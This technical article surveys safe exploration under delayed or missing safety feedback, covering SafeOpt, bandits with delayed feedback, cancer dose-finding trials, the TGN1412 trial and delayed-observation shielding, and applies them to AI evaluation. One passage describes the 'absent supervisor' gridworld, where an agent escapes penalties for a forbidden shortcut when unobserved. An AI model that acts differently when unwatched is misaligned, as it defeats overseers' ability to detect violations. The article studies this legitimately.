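# Delayed and unobservable constraint violations in safe exploration and AI evaluation

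## What do safe exploration methods guarantee, and what feedback do they need?

Safe exploration is the problem of learning by trial and error while keeping every trial, not only the final result, within a stated safety limit. An outcome that crosses the limit is called a constraint violation. The problem arises when the trials themselves can do damage. For example, a robot learning to walk can break its leg, and a physician searching for the best setting of a spinal implant can cause the patient pain. Since the late 2000s, researchers in control theory and machine learning have designed algorithms for such cases, and have proved for some of them that, with high probability, no trial will cause a violation.

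Safety proofs for these methods usually assume that the experimenter can measure, soon after each trial, how close it came to the safety limit. This is easy to arrange in a laboratory where cameras track a drone, but often not in tests of advanced AI systems, where the people responsible may learn of harm weeks or months later, or never. Whether the theory is useful for such tests depends on exactly what the guarantees cover and which measurements they need.

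### A drone that must not crash

A short program with a few adjustable numbers controls a quadrotor, a small drone with four rotors. One number might set how hard the drone corrects an error in its position, and another how strongly it damps its speed. An engineer wants values that give fast, smooth flight, but some values make the drone oscillate and fall. Without an accurate model of the drone, nobody can tell beforehand which values will do this.

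Bayesian optimisation is a common tool for this kind of tuning. It fits a statistical model to the trials made so far and uses it to choose the next trial. This is risky on a real drone. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause explain in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) that the most informative trials tend to be far from the settings already in use, so the method often tries unstable controllers early on.

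Let x be one setting of the controller, and let the constraint function g(x) measure how far a flight with that setting stays within the limit. A setting is safe when g(x) ≥ 0. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016) treats fast rotation as the sign of danger and sets the limit at 0.5 radians per second, so g(x) is 0.5 minus the fastest rotation during the flight. A flight that peaks at 0.4 has a margin of 0.1, while one that peaks at 0.6 has a margin of −0.1 and violates the constraint. Any numerical limit can be written in this form after a shift by a constant, and a drone with several limits has one such function for each.

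The engineer doesn't know g in advance, so can't simply exclude the unsafe settings. The search therefore needs a starting set, S₀, with at least one setting known to be safe. Simulation or experience can often supply such a setting, which usually performs poorly. The drone in the experiments started from a controller that was stable but flew badly.

### SafeOpt, step by step

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, which many later methods build on. It required the performance score of every trial to be at or above a threshold. Berkenkamp and colleagues' version, which is easier to follow, measures performance with f(x) and safety with a separate function, g(x).

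Each round starts with a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over whole functions. Its kernel, a formula for how strongly the values at two settings go together, expresses how smooth the modeller takes g to be. From the readings so far, the Gaussian process yields an estimate μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) for every setting, tried or untried. The standard deviation is small close to past trials and grows with distance from them. Adding and subtracting a multiple β of it gives an upper and a lower confidence bound:

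u(x) = μ(x) + β·σ(x) and l(x) = μ(x) − β·σ(x).

The multiple must be large enough that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true function lies between the bounds at all settings and in all rounds at once, where δ is the risk that the engineer accepts. Berkenkamp and colleagues use β = B + 4s√(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)), where B is an upper limit on how irregular the function may be, s is the scale of the measurement noise, and γ is the most information about the function that the readings so far could contain.

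The next step updates the safe set, which contains the settings that the data so far show to be safe with high probability. It uses a Lipschitz constant L, a cap on how much g can change per unit of distance. If a setting x in the current safe set has the lower bound l(x), then g is at least l(x) − L·r at any setting a distance r from x. Every setting where this bound is zero or more joins the safe set.

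SafeOpt marks two groups of settings within the safe set. The possible maximisers are settings whose upper bound on performance is at least as high as the best lower bound in the set, so any of them could still be the best. The possible expanders are settings, mostly near the edge, where a reading as good as the upper bound would certify at least one new setting as safe. SafeOpt picks the setting with the widest confidence interval across both groups, runs the trial, records the noisy values of f and g, and refits the Gaussian process. It tests settings almost entirely at the edge of the safe set in early rounds, then switches between the edge and the most promising settings in later ones.

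Suppose that x is one-dimensional, that g changes by at most 2 per unit of x, and that a trial at x = 1 gives a reading of 0.6 ± 0.1. The lower bound on g is then 0.5, so g must stay at or above zero within 0.25 of x = 1, and the safe set runs from 0.75 to 1.25. The next trial, at x = 1.25, gives 0.3 ± 0.1. The lower bound there is 0.2, which extends the safe set by 0.1, to 1.35. If the algorithm repeated the trial at 1.25 until the reading narrowed to 0.3 ± 0.05, the safe set would extend to 1.375. This is why SafeOpt may spend several trials on one setting before the safe set grows at all.

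The method also cannot reach some safe regions. If g falls below zero at 1.5 and becomes positive again at 2, the method never reaches the second safe region, however good the controllers there are, because no chain of safe trials leads to it.

### The theorem and its conditions

Sui and colleagues proved that SafeOpt stays safe and finds good settings, and Berkenkamp and colleagues extended the proof to separate constraints. The extended theorem has these conditions:

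- The set of possible settings is finite.
- A known number B bounds the norm of f and g in the function space that belongs to the kernel (a reproducing kernel Hilbert space). Roughly, the true functions are no more irregular than the model allows for.
- Both functions change by at most L per unit of distance, and the engineer knows L.
- The measurement noise averages out to zero, and its tails are no heavier than those of a bell curve of known width.
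- The starting set S₀ contains at least one setting, and every setting in it really is safe.
- β follows the formula given earlier.

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, both every trial satisfies g(x) ≥ 0 and, after some finite number of trials n*, the setting that the algorithm recommends is within ε of the best one that safe steps from S₀ can reach. Here n* is the smallest n for which n/(β²γ) ≥ C(N + 1)/ε², where N is the number of reachable settings and C depends only on the noise. Halving ε therefore requires roughly four times as many trials, or more.

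The probability applies to the whole run, not to each trial. With δ = 0.05, the probability that a run contains any violation is at most 5%. This guarantee depends on strong assumptions. Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023), in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, argue that B is hard to set for an unknown function, so in practice the formal guarantee fails whatever value the engineer chooses. The guarantee can also fail if L is set too low. If g in the example could change by 4 per unit, the margin at 1.25 could be −0.5 when the algorithm runs a trial there.

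Later versions relax some of these requirements. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Bottero, Luis and colleagues, 2024) does not need L and certifies a setting as safe when that setting's own lower bound is zero or more. It still needs B, a safe starting point, and a noisy reading of the constraint after every trial. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) calculates the uncertainty differently but still starts from a non-empty set of safe parameters.

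The experiments show roughly how SafeOpt behaves when its conditions hold only approximately. Sui and colleagues tested it on recorded data, including the muscle responses of rats with spinal injuries to 126 patterns of electrical stimulation. A standard algorithm without a safety rule soon chose patterns below the safety threshold, whereas SafeOpt safely explored a large part of the reachable patterns. On film ratings, a violation meant recommending a film that the user had scored below average. SafeOpt still did this on very rare occasions, but film ratings hardly meet the conditions of a smooth function and known noise.

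Berkenkamp and colleagues fixed β at 2 for the drone experiments, which roughly limits the risk per trial rather than over the whole run. Thirty flights with a simple controller produced no violations. They then switched to a nonlinear controller and kept tracking error, their measure of performance, as the only safety constraint. Hard manoeuvres track a target well, so the algorithm classed them as safe, and the researchers stopped the experiment after the first serious crash. Once they added a limit on rotation, the algorithm avoided the dangerous settings. The theorem covers only what g measures, so it does not rule out a crash that g fails to detect.

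### What the loop assumes about feedback

The listed conditions concern the functions, the noise and the starting point. The algorithm's loop also depends on assumptions about how readings arrive, which are easy to overlook because they hold automatically with laboratory equipment.

1. Every trial returns a result. SafeOpt takes a reading after each trial and has no branch for a missing one. Overhead cameras tracked every drone flight. In the film test, Sui and colleagues let the algorithms choose only among films that the user had in fact rated, so that a rating was always there.

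2. The result is a measured margin, and not only an alarm. Suppose the trial at x = 1.25 had only an alarm, which stayed silent. Silence shows that g(1.25) ≥ 0, and the earlier reading at x = 1 had already established that. The safe set does not grow. The reading of 0.3 moved its edge to 1.35. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, built the same kind of feedback into a toy world in which a robot crosses an island and breaks if it enters the water: at every step the robot receives its distance to the nearest water, so it can turn back while that distance is still positive.

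3. The result arrives before the next decision. The safe set for each trial draws on the reading from the trial before. For the drone, a measured flight lasted five seconds and the computation less than one second on an ordinary laptop, so the order of events was never in doubt.

4. Each result belongs to a known trial. The Gaussian process works on pairs of settings and readings. If someone filed the reading of 0.6 ± 0.1 from x = 1 under x = 1.25, the calculation would certify everything up to 1.5, where the true margin could be as low as −0.3.

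5. The constraint does not change. A reading from the first trial counts as much in the hundredth round as in the second, and in the theorem the safe set never shrinks. Berkenkamp and colleagues do allow for outside influences such as flying speed or battery level. They treat them as measured quantities, however, and assume that for each value that occurs the learner already has at least one safe setting. In this way they raised the drone's speed from 1 to 1.8 metres per second. Wear that nobody measures would leave the old certificates standing.

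Of the five requirements, the need for a margin is perhaps the least obvious, because people who think about safety tend to ask whether an alarm will go off in time. SafeOpt can avoid the first violation only because it learns from safe trials, and a silent alarm gives it almost no information about how safe those trials were.

### No violations, or a budget for them

SafeOpt aims at no violations at all. Other methods accept some, and the literature uses the word "safe" for both.

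Zhang and colleagues' method makes no assumptions about the shape of g, but it allows a fraction α of trials to violate the constraint. The user chooses α. With α = 0.1, a run of 100 trials may contain up to ten violations. The method keeps a running score of how far the violations so far exceed the allowance. When the score rises, the confidence bounds widen and the safe set shrinks. When it reaches a ceiling, the algorithm goes back to the known safe starting points until the score has fallen again. This keeps the violation rate within α for any constraint function if the readings are exact. With noisy readings, it does so with a chosen probability, provided the user can bound the noise.

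This is a real gain, since B and L were the weakest conditions of the older theorem. But the method needs to know immediately after every trial whether that trial was a violation, because the score changes accordingly. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) uses the same kind of score and also computes it from the constraint value of the trial just made.

Budgets are also the usual approach in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a learner improves a policy, a rule for choosing actions, through repeated interaction with its surroundings. Safe Bayesian optimisation handles only a few parameters and typically ignores the fact that one action changes the situation in which the next takes place, two limits that *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) points out. Reinforcement learning describes such chains of actions as a Markov decision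 process. At each step the system is in some state s, the learner takes an action a, the state changes, and the learner receives a reward r. A constrained Markov decision process adds a second number at each step, the cost c, which records how unsafe the step was. In the form that As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ACTSAFE*, use, the task is to find the policy that does the following over an episode of T steps:

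maximise E[Σ r(s, a)] subject to E[Σ c(s, a)] ≤ d.

E is the expected value, the average over many episodes, and d is the budget. If each collision costs 1 and the budget is 0.1, a policy that collides once in every ten episodes satisfies the constraint. The constraint rules out individual accidents only if the budget is zero and costs cannot be negative.

The constraint also doesn't specify whether it must hold during learning or only for the final policy. Many algorithms for constrained Markov decision processes aim for a final policy within the budget but exceed the budget while they learn. As and colleagues point out that these algorithms therefore do not solve the problem of safe exploration. Their algorithm, ActSafe, runs a policy only if its expected cost stays within the budget under the worst model of the environment that is consistent with the data. Because the limit applies to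 expected cost, single accidents can still happen. ActSafe assumes that the cost function is known and learns the system's dynamics, so it has to observe the states it passes through and cannot compute the cost if the harmful state is unobservable.

### Human judgments as the safety reading

*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies the strict version to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts a language model according to people's judgments of its answers. The goal is to make answers as helpful as possible while keeping harmlessness above a minimum. Every policy that runs during training must meet this requirement, including the slightly altered copies of the model that the method tries out to find a direction for improvement.

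Here the margin cannot be measured directly, because evaluators say only whether an answer is acceptable. This kind of yes-or-no feedback gave SafeOpt little information. The method therefore asks many evaluators about many answers and converts the share of favourable verdicts into an estimated margin, using an assumed formula that links the size of the margin to the probability of a yes. It then subtracts the possible error of the estimate. A penalty that grows without limit as the margin approaches zero pushes the policy away from the boundary, and a cap on the step size ensures that no single update uses up more than half of any margin. Under these and several technical conditions, Chen and colleagues prove that with high probability all policies in the run keep a positive margin.

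In a trial with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open language model, none of the method's policies crossed the safety limit. A comparison method that guarantees safety only on average exceeded the limit in 43.5% of its iterations, and in 66.6% to 68.9% of them in a smaller artificial task. The first method's caution reduced its gain in helpfulness, with the score rising from 2.39 to 2.74, compared with 2.94 for the comparison method. The evaluators were simulated and the method adjusted only eight parameters, so the trial is a demonstration under simpler conditions than ordinary training. A policy counts as safe here if its answers are harmless enough on average, so a single harmful answer is not a violation.

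The method demands, if anything, more of its feedback than SafeOpt does. Training has to start from a policy that clears every minimum by a comfortable margin. Each update in the experiment used 1,024 answers with 256 simulated verdicts each, or more than 260,000 verdicts, and the policy could not change until all of them had arrived. The margins need especially accurate estimates because the method divides by them, so close to the boundary a small error in the margin becomes a large error in the direction of the next step. By the leading term of the analysis, halving the error in the final result requires about 256 times as many human judgments.

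### Late signals and absent signals

All these methods fail in some way when the readings stop. Readings can be missing for two different reasons, one of which is that they are late. Suppose the result of the trial at x = 1.25 arrives ten trials afterwards. It is as informative as it would have been on time, and a learner that kept to the range from 0.75 to 1.25 in the meantime has lost only time. The detection lag is the time from a violation until the people responsible recognise it. If they can put an upper limit on the lag, they can conclude that there was no violation once that time has passed without a report.

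The other reason is that no reading will ever come. Leike and colleagues also built a toy environment for this case. The agent can take a shortcut across a forbidden tile. It loses 30 points for doing so if a supervisor is present and nothing if the supervisor is absent, which happens in half of the episodes. The researchers' own score, hidden from the agent, deducts the 30 points in both cases. Waiting does not help here, because the missing penalty will never arrive. The detection probability q is the chance that a violation is ever reported. If q is below 1, even a long silence does not rule out a violation.

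The agent in that toy world can see whether the supervisor is there, but most learners, and most people who run tests, have only censored feedback. When no violation has been reported, the behavior may be safe or the report may not have arrived yet, and they cannot tell from the lack of a report alone whether one is late or will never come.

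## Does the guarantee survive when a violation is reported late?

A guarantee like SafeOpt's still holds when results arrive late, as long as the learner certifies settings using only the results it has received and the length of the delay does not depend on the result. The delay then only slows the learner down. This applies to separate trials, such as drone flights that each start afresh. Systems in which the effects of one action carry over to the next need a different analysis.

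### Certifying from the results in hand

Suppose every drone result arrives ten trials late. At trial 50 the learner has the results of the first 40, and it computes the same safe set from them as a learner with prompt results would have. SafeOpt's theorem covers every setting in that set, and g does not change between trials, so a setting that was safe to try at trial 41 is still safe at trial 50. Random delays complicate this a little because results arrive out of order. The confidence bounds still hold, with a slightly larger β, as long as the results received so far are a fair sample of all the results, which they are if the delay is independent of the outcome.

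The standard deviation σ(x) of a Gaussian process depends only on where the trials took place, not on what they measured, so a program can shrink it as soon as a trial starts. Desautels, Krause and Burdick (2014), in *Parallelizing Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoffs in Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, use this property to run many trials at once. Their algorithm, GP-BUCB, takes the estimate μ(x) from the received results but includes the pending trials in σ(x), which keeps it from launching ten nearly identical trials in a row. This makes the intervals "overconfident". They are too narrow by a factor of exp(I), where I is the information that the pending results will provide about the setting. If that is one bit, the intervals have to be twice as wide. GP-BUCB therefore widens all its intervals by a factor large enough for the worst case.

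This correction matters more when there is a safety limit. Suppose the received results put g at 0.2 ± 0.3 for an untried setting, and pending trials nearby will halve the uncertainty. A learner that counts those trials before their results arrive puts g at 0.2 ± 0.15. Its lower bound is then 0.05, so it certifies the setting as safe even though g could still be −0.1. A safe learner can count pending trials when choosing which safe setting would be most informative to test, but it must leave them out when deciding which settings are safe.

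Most research on delay concerns bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses an option and sees only the result of that choice. The usual measure is regret, the total reward lost compared with always choosing the best option. In *Delayed Feedback in Kernel Bandits*, Vakili, Bernacchia and colleagues (2023) leave results that have not yet arrived out of their estimate and prove that regret over T trials is at most of the order of √(γT) + E[τ], up to logarithmic factors. Here γ is again the most information that the readings could contain, and E[τ] is the average delay. An average delay of 300 trials therefore adds a term of the order of 300 to the bound, whether the run has ten thousand trials or a million. The proof assumes that delays are independent of the results and that very long delays are rare.

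In simulations in *Parallelizing Exploration–Exploitation Tradeoffs with Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2012), the conference version of the GP-BUCB paper, a learner that received results in batches of ten lagged behind one with prompt results until the first batch arrived, and then performed about as well. On recorded muscle responses of rats with spinal injuries, the batch learner did better. It found the best electrode pair in about 40 of 100 runs, compared with 18 for the prompt learner, because having no results at first forced it to spread its trials widely. A learner with a safety limit cannot benefit in this way, since the limit rules out wide early exploration.

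None of these results includes a limit that every trial must respect. *Prudent-Banker* (2026) calls its method safe, but "safe" there means not falling far behind a baseline strategy. It proves that delay adds a loss that grows with the square root of the total delay. A learner with a limit on every trial may lose more time than the regret bounds suggest, because the safe set grows mainly through readings near its edge. If each reading takes 30 days, each outward step takes at least 30 days and ten steps take at least 300. Extra trials inside the safe set do little to shorten this.

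### Silence and the number of pending tests

The argument so far assumes that the learner knows which results are missing, but with censored feedback it doesn't. Vernade, Carpentier and colleagues (2018), in *Linear Bandits with Stochastic Delayed Feedback*, study the same problem in online shops. A shop receives a signal when a visitor buys a recommended product, perhaps hours later, but no signal when the visitor decides against it.

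In Vernade and colleagues' solution, the algorithm permanently records a zero if no purchase has been reported after a cut-off of m rounds. Its estimates therefore approach the true rate multiplied by the share of events reported within m rounds. This does little harm when the only aim is to rank products, because all the estimates shrink by the same factor. But it matters when an estimate is compared with a fixed safety limit. Suppose that at most 1% of tests may cause harm, that 2% do, and that a third of those cases are reported within the window. The recorded rate settles at about 0.67%, so an unsafe system appears to meet the limit.

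A simple calculation shows how many violations can accumulate before anyone hears of one. Suppose a laboratory runs n tests of an AI system per day, each test causes a violation with probability p, independently of the others, and every violation comes to light after exactly L days. At any time after the first L days, n × L tests are too recent to have produced a report. The expected number of violations among them is

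n × L × p.

With 10 tests a day, a reporting lag of 30 days and a 1% probability that each test causes a violation, the expected number of violations during the lag is 10 × 30 × 0.01 = 3. By the thirtieth day, the laboratory has run 300 tests and the probability of at least one violation is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%, but no report can have arrived. If testing continues until the first report, the expected total is four violations, counting the first and three more in the 30 days before its report arrives.

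On day 30, the absence of reported violations is no evidence of safety. On day 60, it is evidence about the 300 tests from the first 30 days, because if p were 1%, there would be only a 5% chance of no violations among them. The results of the second month's 300 tests are still unknown, and p may be much higher than 1%. If the laboratory has moved to a setting that violates the limit every time, all 300 pending tests are violations.

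Reacting promptly to the first report changes none of these figures. If the laboratory cannot shorten the lag, it can still limit the number of pending tests. Desautels and colleagues describe a learner that stops submitting trials when its fixed-length queue is full. Their regret bound depends on the largest number of pending trials rather than on the delay in days. Limiting the queue also caps the number of unnoticed violations. With ten tests pending and p = 1%, the expected number is 0.1, but the laboratory must slow from ten tests a day to one every three days.

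### When worse outcomes take longer to appear

The assumption that delay is independent of outcome is a strong one for harm. Suppose that at some setting, 70 of every 100 trials have good outcomes that are visible within a day, while the other 30 have bad outcomes that take two months to appear. After one month, every observed outcome is good. Running a thousand trials would still produce only good results by then, and the confidence interval would narrow around the wrong value.

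*Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits with Unrestricted Delay Distributions* (Lancewicki, Segal and colleagues, 2021) analyses delays of this kind and mentions clinical trials, where some side effects surface later than others. In one simulation with three options, the best option's successes and the other two options' failures arrived 5,000 rounds late. A standard algorithm that drops options once they look inferior dropped the best one and kept losing reward for the rest of the run.

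Their remedy is to give each missing result its worst possible value in the lower confidence bound and its best possible value in the upper one. For example, suppose safety margins lie between −1 and 1, and 80 of 100 trials at a setting have returned an average margin of 0.5. If the 20 missing trials all had a margin of −1, the overall average would be (80 × 0.5 − 20)/100 = 0.2, so the setting still passes if sampling error is below 0.2. If only 60 trials had returned, with the same average, the result would be (60 × 0.5 − 40)/100 = −0.1, and the learner would have to wait.

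The wait can be long. When delay is independent of the outcome, Lancewicki and colleagues' bound on regret depends on the time by which half of the results have arrived. When delay depends on the outcome, the bound depends on the time by which a fraction 1 − Δ/4 have arrived, where Δ is the smallest gap between the best option and another. For a gap of 0.2, this is 95% of the results. The paper also shows that some such wait is unavoidable, by constructing two problems that no algorithm can tell apart until the late results arrive. The remedy also requires a known worst value, because if the harm from a single trial has no upper limit, one missing result makes the lower bound useless.

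Delay can also be informative. Schlisselberg, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Delay as Payoff in MAB*, consider data packets in a network, where the travel time is itself the quantity to minimize. If a packet has not arrived after 50 milliseconds, its travel time is at least 50 milliseconds, so a longer wait means a worse outcome. When harm surfaces slowly, a long wait without a report is evidence that no harm occurred, but only to the extent that harm would have surfaced by then. The experimenter has to know how the lag depends on the outcome before treating silence as evidence either way.

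### Limits that move and harm that adds up

Even if the learner reads every result correctly, the guarantee can also fail because the constraint changes before the result arrives. Suppose wear can reduce a drone's safety margin by up to 0.01 a day. A result that establishes a margin of at least 0.2 is then valid for 20 days after the flight. If it takes 30 days to arrive, the margin could already be −0.1. The learner therefore has to subtract the largest possible drift since each reading was taken. Once the delay exceeds the established margin divided by the maximum rate of drift, the reading can no longer certify safety.

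The other failure occurs when harm accumulates over trials that are each harmless alone. *Dose-finding designs for cumulative toxicities using multiple constraints* (Lee, Ursino and colleagues, 2017) describes a clinical trial of the cancer drug erlotinib in which few patients had a side effect severe enough to count as a violation. But many had moderate side effects, which led patients to stop treatment in later cycles. To address this, the paper sets separate limits for severe and moderate toxicity.

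Late results make a cumulative limit much harder to respect. Suppose the total harm must not exceed 100 units and each trial adds between 0 and 5. A learner with prompt results can stop when the total reaches 95. With late results, it has to assume 5 units for each pending trial, so it can have at most 20 pending, and fewer as the known total rises. The laboratory with 300 pending tests would have to reserve 1,500 units. Certifying each trial separately does not protect the limit, because the limit applies to their sum.

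### A theorem for censored feedback

*Rectified Pessimistic-Optimistic Learning for Stochastic Continuum-armed Bandit with Constraints* (Guo, Zhu and Liu, 2022) proves a result for delayed feedback on both reward and constraint. It extends *Bayesian Optimization under Stochastic Delayed Feedback* (Verma, Dai and Low, 2022), which had no constraint. The algorithm does not need a safe starting point. In each round it picks the setting that maximizes an optimistic estimate of reward minus a penalty for breaking the constraint. The penalty factor is at least √t in round t and rises further when reported costs exceed the limit. Results that have not arrived within m rounds count as zero, as in the online shop.

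In the notation used here, where g(x) is the safety margin, Guo and colleagues' measure of harm is the total violation

V(T) = Σ max(0, −g(x)),

summed over all T trials. Each trial contributes the amount by which it crosses the limit, and safe trials contribute nothing. Some earlier work simply added up the values of the constraint function, so that safe trials could make up for unsafe ones. Guo and colleagues show how weak that is with a sequence that alternates between one unit inside the limit and one unit outside it. Over 1,000 rounds the sum never exceeds zero, although 500 rounds are violations.

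Their theorem states that, with high probability, both regret and total violation are at most of the order of

(γ/ρ)(√T + m) + mγ,

where ρ is the probability that a result arrives within m rounds. If ρ is one half, the first term doubles. A longer window raises ρ but also raises m, and Vernade and colleagues suggest twice the average delay, which guarantees that ρ is at least one half. For the laboratory with 10 tests a day, a 30-day window means m = 300. Over 10,000 tests √T is only 100, so most of the bound comes from the delay. In simulations with an average delay of 15 rounds, the algorithm had lower regret and less total violation than three methods designed for prompt feedback.

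Since γ grows slowly for smooth functions, the bound grows more slowly than T, and the average violation per trial tends to zero. This is much weaker than having no violations. If the total were exactly √T, going from ten thousand trials to a million would reduce the average from 0.01 to 0.001 but increase the total from 100 to 1,000. The bound also doesn't show how the total is distributed, so a total of 100 could be a hundred violations of size 1 or a single violation of size 100.

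Guo and colleagues' algorithm allows some violations by design. SafeOpt requires proof that a setting is safe, but this algorithm waives the penalty for any setting that might be safe, meaning that the upper confidence bound on its margin is zero or more. Without a safe starting point, the algorithm has no alternative, because it can find the limit only by crossing it. Such violations can be acceptable when they mean a slow network or an overspent budget, but not when a single one does irreversible damage.

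The theorem also assumes that delays are independent of outcomes and that the constraint stays fixed. Guo and colleagues have a separate theorem for changing constraints, which uses only recent readings and lets total violation grow roughly as T^(3/4), but it assumes prompt feedback. Neither theorem covers delayed feedback about a constraint that has since changed.

### How drug trials raise doses while toxicity is pending

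Medicine has dealt with late harm for decades. In a phase I trial of a cancer drug, investigators look for the maximum tolerated dose, the highest dose with an acceptable risk of severe side effects, usually 20% to 30%. They start with a low dose and raise it as results come in. Like the budget methods of reinforcement learning, these trials allow some violations and are designed to keep them near a target rate.

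Traditional dose-finding designs watch each patient for one treatment cycle, often about a month. *Dose finding studies for therapies with late-onset toxicities* (Barnett, Boix and colleagues, 2022) cites a review of 445 patients in 36 trials in which 57% of severe toxicities occurred after the first cycle. Longer follow-up slows the trial. *Handling Incomplete or Late-Onset Toxicities in Early-Phase Dose-Finding Clinical Trials* (Yin, Mander and colleagues, 2024) calculates that a pancreatic cancer trial that took 75 weeks would have taken 162 if each dose decision had waited for complete follow-up.

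That trial used the time-to-event continual reassessment method (TITE-CRM), which weights each patient without toxicity by how much of the follow-up period they have completed. Let F be the probability that a given dose causes severe toxicity during the whole follow-up period, and w the share of the period that a patient has completed. The likelihood is the probability of the data under an assumed toxicity rate. Each patient contributes one factor to it, which is F if they have had severe toxicity and 1 − wF if they have not.

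If follow-up lasts 90 days and three patients have each gone 30 days without toxicity, each has w = 1/3. At an assumed toxicity rate of 0.3, each contributes 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, so the likelihood is 0.9³ = 0.73. After full follow-up without toxicity, it would be 0.7³ = 0.34. At a rate of 0.1, the likelihood is 0.90 after 30 days and 0.73 after 90. The first 30 days therefore raise the plausibility of the lower rate relative to the higher one by a factor of about 1.2, and the full 90 days raise it by a factor of about 2.1. The method combines these contributions across all patients and doses using a curve that relates dose to toxicity. The next patient receives the dose whose estimated toxicity is closest to the target.

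Barnett and colleagues compared TITE-CRM with other designs in 5,000 simulated trials per scenario, each with six doses, at most 30 patients and three six-week cycles. With few stopping rules, TITE-CRM chose the correct dose in 80% of trials when the correct dose was the lowest, but in fewer than 30% when it was the fourth. In another scenario, the risk in the first cycle jumped from 5% at the third dose to 80% at the fourth. Most of the designs gave the fourth dose to about as many patients as the third, which shows that a smooth model gives little protection against a sudden jump in risk.

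One of the other designs, R-mTPI2, checks each decision against the best and worst cases for the pending patients, much as Lancewicki and colleagues do for missing rewards. When the fourth dose was correct, R-mTPI2 trials lasted 95 weeks on average, compared with 55 for TITE-CRM. R-mTPI2 chose that dose in fewer than 30% of its trials.

TITE-CRM's weak point is the weight w. Setting w to the completed share of follow-up assumes that toxicity is equally likely at any time in the period. If all toxicity instead occurs in the last 30 of the 90 days, three patients who have reached day 60 provide no information about the toxicity rate, so their likelihood should be 1 whatever the rate. At an assumed rate of 0.3, TITE-CRM gives them a likelihood of 0.8³ ≈ 0.51, which wrongly counts as evidence against that rate. The method therefore lowers its risk estimate and may raise the dose just before the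 first toxicities appear.

Barnett and colleagues' simulations do not test this case, because the risk in them falls by two thirds from each cycle to the next. About 77% of toxicities occur in the first cycle, which TITE-CRM gives only a third of the credit, so the weights err toward caution there. In real trials the direction of the error is often unknown. Yin and colleagues found that 54% of the 61 published TITE-CRM trials used the uniform weights, and that 57% did not report when toxicities occurred, so readers cannot check the assumption in those trials. Investigators can use other weights, such as separate ones for early and late toxicity, but they need to know the likely timing in advance to choose them.

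Trials also add fixed rules to the model, but investigators may not always follow them. In the pancreatic cancer trial, two participants had to complete nine weeks at one dose before anyone received a higher one. Yin and colleagues' reconstruction shows that the fifth participant received the higher dose when only one participant had completed the nine weeks. They suggest that the investigators may have added up several patients' partial follow-up to reach the equivalent of two full nine-week periods. This would treat several short periods without observed toxicity as equal to one long one, which is wrong if toxicity comes late.

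### Acting faster than the signal

On 13 March 2006, six healthy young men in a London trial became the first people to be infused with TGN1412, an experimental antibody that stimulates the immune system. The review *TGN1412: From Discovery to Disaster* reports that all six began to react severely soon after the first infusion, as their immune cells released large amounts of signalling molecules. *Living in LALA land?*, a history of antibody engineering, describes the reaction as life-threatening and says it left some of the men with permanent injuries.

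The detection lag here was far shorter than in any of the cancer trials, but the gaps between infusions were shorter still, so all six men had received the drug before the first reaction could warn the investigators. If infusions start ten minutes apart, for example, and the first symptoms take an hour, the sixth person receives the drug ten minutes before the first one falls ill. Staggered dosing prevents this. Investigators treat one volunteer, then wait longer than a reaction should take to appear before treating the next, which keeps the number of pending tests in the formula above at one.

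Staggering would have protected five of the men but not the first. His safety depended on the starting dose, which the developers had set at a fraction of a dose that caused no adverse effects in animals. The review calls that calculation "dangerously wrong" and points to a subtle difference between the drug's target in humans and in primates. In SafeOpt's terms, the starting set contained an unsafe setting, and changing the timing of later trials cannot make that setting safe.

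The method also works only if the lag is short enough to wait out. According to *Living in LALA land?*, the official inquiry into the trial led to considerable changes in later first-in-human studies. Newer drugs, however, can cause harm much more slowly. *Design considerations for early-phase clinical trials of immune-oncology agents* reports data on 576 patients who took nivolumab, a drug that activates the immune system against cancer. The median time to a side effect ranged from 5.0 weeks for the skin to 15.1 weeks for the kidneys. With 15.1 weeks between patients, treating six people would take about 75 weeks, and half of the kidney reactions would still appear after the next patient had received the drug.

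## How does reinforcement learning handle safety costs that come late?

Investigators can postpone the next drone flight or the next patient until the last result is in, but a car in traffic cannot pause, and its situation keeps changing before the safety signal arrives. In reinforcement learning, this signal can come late because the sensors deliver outdated observations, because the violation happens long after the action that made it unavoidable, or because a supervisor judges an episode only once it is over. Researchers have developed different methods for each kind of delay. Some prevent violations during learning, while others only make them rarer over time.

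### Acting on an old picture of the surroundings

*Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues, 2023) uses a shield to keep a car safe when its sensor data are out of date. The shield checks every action before the car carries it out and replaces any action that could lead to a violation. Any program can propose the actions, including a learner that has only just started training.

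The shield comes from solving a game between the environment, which controls the other cars and pedestrians, and the agent, which controls the shielded car. The agent loses if the game ever reaches an unsafe state, such as a collision. The solution is the set of states from which the agent can ensure it never loses, whatever the environment does. In each of these states, the shield allows every action that keeps the car within the set and blocks the rest. It therefore steps in at the last moment when it can still guarantee safety.

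This construction assumes that the shield has the current state. With a delay of k steps, it has only the state from k steps ago and the list of k actions the car has taken since. It can compute how those actions affected the car, but not what other road users did in the meantime. It therefore has to consider every state that the old state and those actions could have led to, which the paper calls the forward set.

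Suppose the sensors show another car 40 metres from a crossing, travelling at 10 metres per second. In the paper's model, a car can speed up or slow down by 2 metres per second each second. If the observation is one second old, the other car is now between 29 and 31 metres away and is moving at 8 to 12 metres per second. Driving across first may be safe if the other car has braked and fatal if it has accelerated. The shield may therefore permit an action only if it is safe in every possible state, not just the most likely one.

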